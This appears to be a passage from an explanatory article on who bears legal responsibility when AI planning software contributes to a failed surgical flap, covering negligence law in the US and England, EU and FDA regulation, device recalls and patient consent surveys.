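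Hashimoto and colleagues, writing for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, trace the risks of surgical AI to the AI system, the clinician who uses it and the institution that deploys it. In this invented case, all three fail, and each failure could lead to a claim.

| Source of risk | What went wrong | Possible claim | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | No tests on scarred abdomens, and a warning that was easy to miss | Defective design, negligent testing or failure to warn | Manufacturer |
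| Clinician | The surgeon used the vessel despite the faint pulse | Medical negligence | Surgeon or her employer |
| Deployment | The hospital did not check the software's limits or train its staff on them | Negligent selection or oversight | Hospital |

The patient can bring all three claims, and each defendant can blame the other two. Hashimoto and colleagues compare such accidents to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. A prominent warning, a question before the purchase or a second check with the probe might have saved this flap.

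### The claims over a lost flap

In the United States, a surgeon is negligent if her care falls below that of a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, she falls below that standard if she follows an AI recommendation that a prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. The faint pulse makes the negligence claim fairly strong. The claim would be much weaker if both vessels had sounded alike and the scan had looked normal.

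English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. The Bolitho case added in 1997 that those doctors' view must stand up to logical analysis. The test still applies when AI is involved, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, agrees but notes that no case law has yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians using AI. When a program is new, few surgeons may have enough experience with it to say what counts as responsible use.

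The patient must also prove that the choice of vessel caused the loss, which may be harder, because some flaps fail on good vessels too. Suppose 3% of flaps fail on a good vessel and 5% on one like hers. Of every five flaps lost on the poor vessel, three would have failed anyway, so the chance that the choice caused her loss is 40%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%. On statistics alone, she would win only if the poor vessel had more than doubled the risk. But if the surgeon reopened the flap and found hardly any blood coming through the perforator even though the joins were open, the choice of vessel would be the likely cause.

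She will also need to know what the software displayed on the day. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner’s Court* (2026) lists questions that an English inquest might raise after a death involving AI, including which version was running, whether its output was advisory and what influence it had. A negligence claim over a lost flap would raise the same questions, although the loss would not lead to an inquest. NHS Resolution tells hospitals to record which tools and versions they use and when.

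The patient could argue that the manufacturer tested the software badly or failed to warn of a known limit. The manufacturer would reply that the warning was in the manual and that the surgeon made the decision. Patients may soon have a stronger position in the European Union, where the new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

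In England, NHS Resolution considers a patient far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated her than against the AI's manufacturer. According to Clyde & Co's article, NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, will have a "non-delegable" duty of care when they use AI, which means that a trust remains responsible even if it left part of the work to someone else. The trust can try to recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards, but this depends on the contract. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require manufacturers to carry enough insurance and to agree in advance how the money would be recovered. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that companies may use the same contracts to shift the risk onto the hospital.

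An NHS surgeon therefore rarely pays for such a mistake herself, although she may still face a complaint or an investigation. NHS cover applies even if she used AI in a way her hospital had not approved, as long as she was treating NHS patients as part of her job. It does not cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence.

Plastic surgeons do much of their aesthetic work privately, where they depend on their own insurance. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes a professional liability clause from Hamilton Select that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. A surgeon with that clause who asked an LLM about a facelift might not be covered if the operation went wrong, even if the LLM's advice had little to do with the problem.

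### Blame for following, blame for refusing

Hashimoto and colleagues write that a surgeon might be negligent for following a flawed recommendation, or for ignoring one that was better than her own judgement. The surgeon in the example followed bad advice. If the software had instead recommended the good vessel, and she had chosen another and the flap had died, the patient's lawyer could show the court a plan that would probably have worked.

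| | Argument against the surgeon | Her best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | Her own checks should have warned her | She checked, and the evidence agreed with the software |
| Rejected right advice | She ignored a recommendation that would have saved the flap | She had a good reason at the time and wrote it down |

Courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool. Hashimoto and colleagues note that doctors have lost cases after relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software, because judges expected them to verify critical information themselves. There is less guidance on doctors who reject a tool's advice. *AI In Clinical Negligence Claims*, by the English law firm Smith Partnership, compares this with departing from a clinical guideline. A doctor may have a sensible reason specific to the patient, but must be able to explain it.

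The two risks may not stay equal. The standard of care depends partly on what other surgeons do, so if most of them come to use planning software, a surgeon who rejects its advice will have to justify her decision more fully. She may then follow the software when she is unsure because that is easier to defend, which would make automation bias worse. Whether she follows or rejects the advice, a short note such as "Faint pulse at the recommended vessel, strong pulse 3 centimetres to the side" gives her some protection. It takes a few seconds to write and shows a court what she knew before the flap's outcome was known.

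### How the public and mock jurors assign blame

In the surveys that Dina and colleagues summarise, the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often assign liability to developers and institutions. This may be because patients meet the doctor, while doctors know how little of the system they control. Physicians given hypothetical cases accepted personal moral responsibility but also wanted institutions to share it.

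According to Dina and colleagues, mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of care. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the general public in which clinicians who rejected AI advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame if the patient was harmed. Providing standard care may therefore not be enough to protect a surgeon if a jury hears that the AI recommended something else.

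In another experiment described by Dina and colleagues, institutions received more blame after an accident involving AI unless the clinicians had visibly engaged with its output. This gives hospitals a reason to record what the surgeon checked, but it could also tempt them to collect signatures without making sure that the surgeon checked anything.

All of these studies used hypothetical cases. Real jurors hear days of evidence, get instructions from a judge and deliberate together. English negligence cases almost never have a jury. The findings are therefore better evidence of what people think is fair than of how courts will rule.

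### The objection to naming the surgeon

Most guidance keeps the surgeon as the final decision-maker. Congdon, in *AI in the OR*, quotes a surgeon in a focus group as saying that responsibility "at the end of the day falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. In studies cited by Hashimoto and colleagues, surgeons generally accepted this responsibility and described themselves as captain of the ship.

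Critics object that a captain has more control than a surgeon. The surgeon in the example did not choose the software, could not inspect its training data and could not find out how well it had worked in other patients with scars. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Doctors' organisations use the term "liability sink". Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, wants whoever can best control the risk to be responsible. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, it does not oppose AI in the NHS but argues that doctors should not automatically be held liable for a tool that someone else developed, supplied or implemented.

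The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up to advise the British government, has also warned that clinicians could become a liability sink, and said they should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. Its call for evidence drew responses from 761 people and organisations. In every group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. People who answer such calls tend to have a grievance or an interest, so the share among all clinicians and patients may be lower.

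One argument is that patients need one person who is answerable for their care. Sánchez contrasts ordinary care, where an identified, licensed clinician is accountable, with algorithmic care, where accountability spreads across developers, deployers and users. A patient who has lost a flap wants someone to explain what happened and plan the next operation. She should not first have to find out whether the fault lay in the training data or in the decision to buy the system.

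Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. The surgeon can explain, apologise and put things right without having to pay for a defect she could not have found. The English system already works roughly like this, since the patient claims against the trust and the trust can pursue the manufacturer. The arrangement fails if the contract gives the trust no way to recover its money, because the manufacturer then has less reason to make the software safer. It also does little for surgeons in private practice.

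In September 2026 the Commission made 44 recommendations (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). It recommended that contracts clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, and that providers train their staff (Mondaq, *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026), but the details of the new rules are still to come. Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. This is a serious gap, because a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer gives little help to a patient who wants to claim against the manufacturer directly.

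### What regulators require

Negligence law applies after an injury, while regulators try to prevent one. In the United States, some decision support never reaches the regulator. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
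3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that marks perforators on a CT scan fails the first condition, as does a camera system that monitors a flap. A program that takes the facts a surgeon enters and matches them to published guidelines could meet all four. The fourth condition relies on the surgeon to do the checking that the FDA does not.

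Hashimoto and colleagues are particularly worried about general-purpose LLMs. The FDA has not evaluated these commercial systems as clinical decision support, and users can bypass the developers' limits on medical use by changing the prompt.

For software that counts as a device, the FDA has proposed basing its level of scrutiny on how much the output matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This helps the manufacturer fix problems quickly, but the version a surgeon uses may then differ from the one the FDA first reviewed.

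The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

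Under the Act as passed, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 did not yet apply to such devices in December 2026.

Dina and colleagues see a parallel between the Act's oversight duty and the argument that clinicians should reason alongside the AI instead of holding a nominal veto. But Article 14 requires less than that, because a manufacturer can comply by making it possible for a surgeon to understand and override the plan, even if no one gives her the time to do it.

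### Recalls of AI devices

A device cleared by regulators may still not work as intended. In an August 2025 research letter described by Reuters, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

Fewer than one in ten AI devices were on that list of recalls, based on Reuters' figure of roughly 680 authorised by the FDA by the end of 2022. A recall can mean a software update or a new instruction while the device stays in use, and the fault may have nothing to do with the AI. The early timing of the recalls is more worrying than the total, because a fault that appears within months might have shown up in a proper trial.

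Most AI devices reach the American market without tests on patients, because the FDA allows manufacturers to show that a device is similar to one already authorised, which may have had no AI at all. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for examining these applications lost their jobs or left in early 2025. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is recruiting.

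If the manufacturer had recalled the planning software a month before the operation on the patient in the example, and the hospital had not installed the update, her claim against the hospital would be much easier to prove. Hashimoto and colleagues consider that failing to install updates, or to withdraw a system that performs badly, could breach a hospital's duty to provide safe equipment.

### Who may use the software

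Hashimoto and colleagues want each hospital to have a committee that reviews AI systems and a senior officer who follows their performance. They also suggest certifying surgeons for specific tools once they have learned how each tool fails, which patients it suits and when to override it. They argue that a surgeon who uses a tool without the certificate and does not tell the patient could be failing to obtain informed consent, even if she operates well.

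Certification would give courts a clear fact to consider, but it is weaker evidence of safety. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on LLMs, yet planted errors still misled them. Testing surgeons on a mix of good and wrong plans would reveal more about them than a certificate of attendance. The white paper also recommends that the software itself refuse unsuitable patients, which in the example might have helped more than any course.

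Hashimoto and colleagues look to the specialty societies to write such tests. Plastic surgeons would need their own, because SAGES represents surgeons who do quite different operations. Many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, while developers and hospital administrators are always present, according to a 2026 *JAMA* article quoted by Congdon.

### What to tell the patient

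Consent is valid only if the patient understands the operation, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues would add the AI's role, how it could fail, how the surgeon will check it, how much experience the surgeon has with it, and what care would look like without it. That is a lot to cover in one appointment, and a patient who is told about every AI program in use may miss the most important information.

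Under the 2015 Montgomery ruling, a surgeon in England must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient in that position would consider significant. This means the surgeon may not need to mention software that only outlines a breast on a scan, but probably does need to mention software that chooses the vessel. In the example, the surgeon could have briefly explained to the woman that a program suggests which vessel to use, that the manufacturer has not tested it on people with scars like hers, and that the surgeon will check its choice with a probe and can plan the operation without it. The surgeon would have needed to know about the missing tests to say this, so a hospital that fails to pass on the software's limits can also undermine consent.

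If a surgeon can't explain why the software prefers one operation, she can't fully explain the choice to the patient. Hashimoto and colleagues expect that lawyers could challenge the patient's consent after a bad result. The surgeon can reduce this risk by giving her own reasons for the operation and treating the software's preference as an extra opinion.

Patients seem to want to know when clinicians use AI. In the research that Dina and colleagues review, they reacted badly when clinicians did not disclose it. Before his patients decide, Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon interviewed by Congdon, shows them examples of robotic surgery and discusses why he would use it, its risks and its possible benefits.

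### What patients would accept

Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people in Tennessee who had recently had surgery. Of these, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with a robot that did some steps by itself. Fewer were willing to let the robot control the instruments (43%, or 46% in the paper's abstract) or make decisions that could leave the patient disabled (14%). Everyone expected the surgeon to be in the room.

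The researchers also asked what patients would need to know before agreeing:

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the surgeon will use the robot | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| What kind of control the robot will have | 78% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to using the robot | 74% |
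| The robot's limitations | 60% |
| What the surgeon or hospital pays the manufacturer | 22% |

The question in the last row was about money going to the manufacturer, so the low figure does not show that patients are indifferent to conflicts of interest. They might care more about money going from the manufacturer to the surgeon. According to Reuters, the surgeon in the TruDi lawsuits had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from the company that sold the system.

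Some patients compared the robot to a trainee, since they would also want to know if a junior doctor would be doing part of the operation. Others worried that surgeons would come to depend on the robot and be unable to finish the operation if the robot failed.

Fewer than one in ten of the people Wu and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers began by describing the benefits of such robots and avoided the term "AI", which could have made the answers more favourable than they would be in a clinic. The British public also seems open to AI in healthcare on similar terms. Research by the Health Foundation found that people want accurate tools and meaningful human oversight, as Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports.

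The planned Romanian experiment on facial reconstruction comes closest to plastic surgery. Dina and colleagues aim to recruit 300 adults online, who will read all four scenarios, in which the AI's role ranges from marking the anatomy to writing the whole plan. Participants will see the scenarios in one of four orders, so that tiredness or the first scenario does not distort the comparison. After each one, they will rate how acceptable it is, how much they trust it and how risky it seems. They will also rate how much responsibility they assign to the surgeon, the hospital, the AI developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty.

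The team had not begun collecting data when it published its plan in September 2026. It expects acceptance to fall and responsibility to shift from the surgeon to the developer as the software takes over more of the planning. The scenarios also differ in what the software does, so a fall in acceptance could partly reflect unease about simulated faces or complicated technology. To separate these explanations, the team will ask how sophisticated each system seems. It also plans to explore whether people distinguish moral from legal responsibility. If they do, patients might accept that the surgeon answers personally for the result while the manufacturer pays for a defect.
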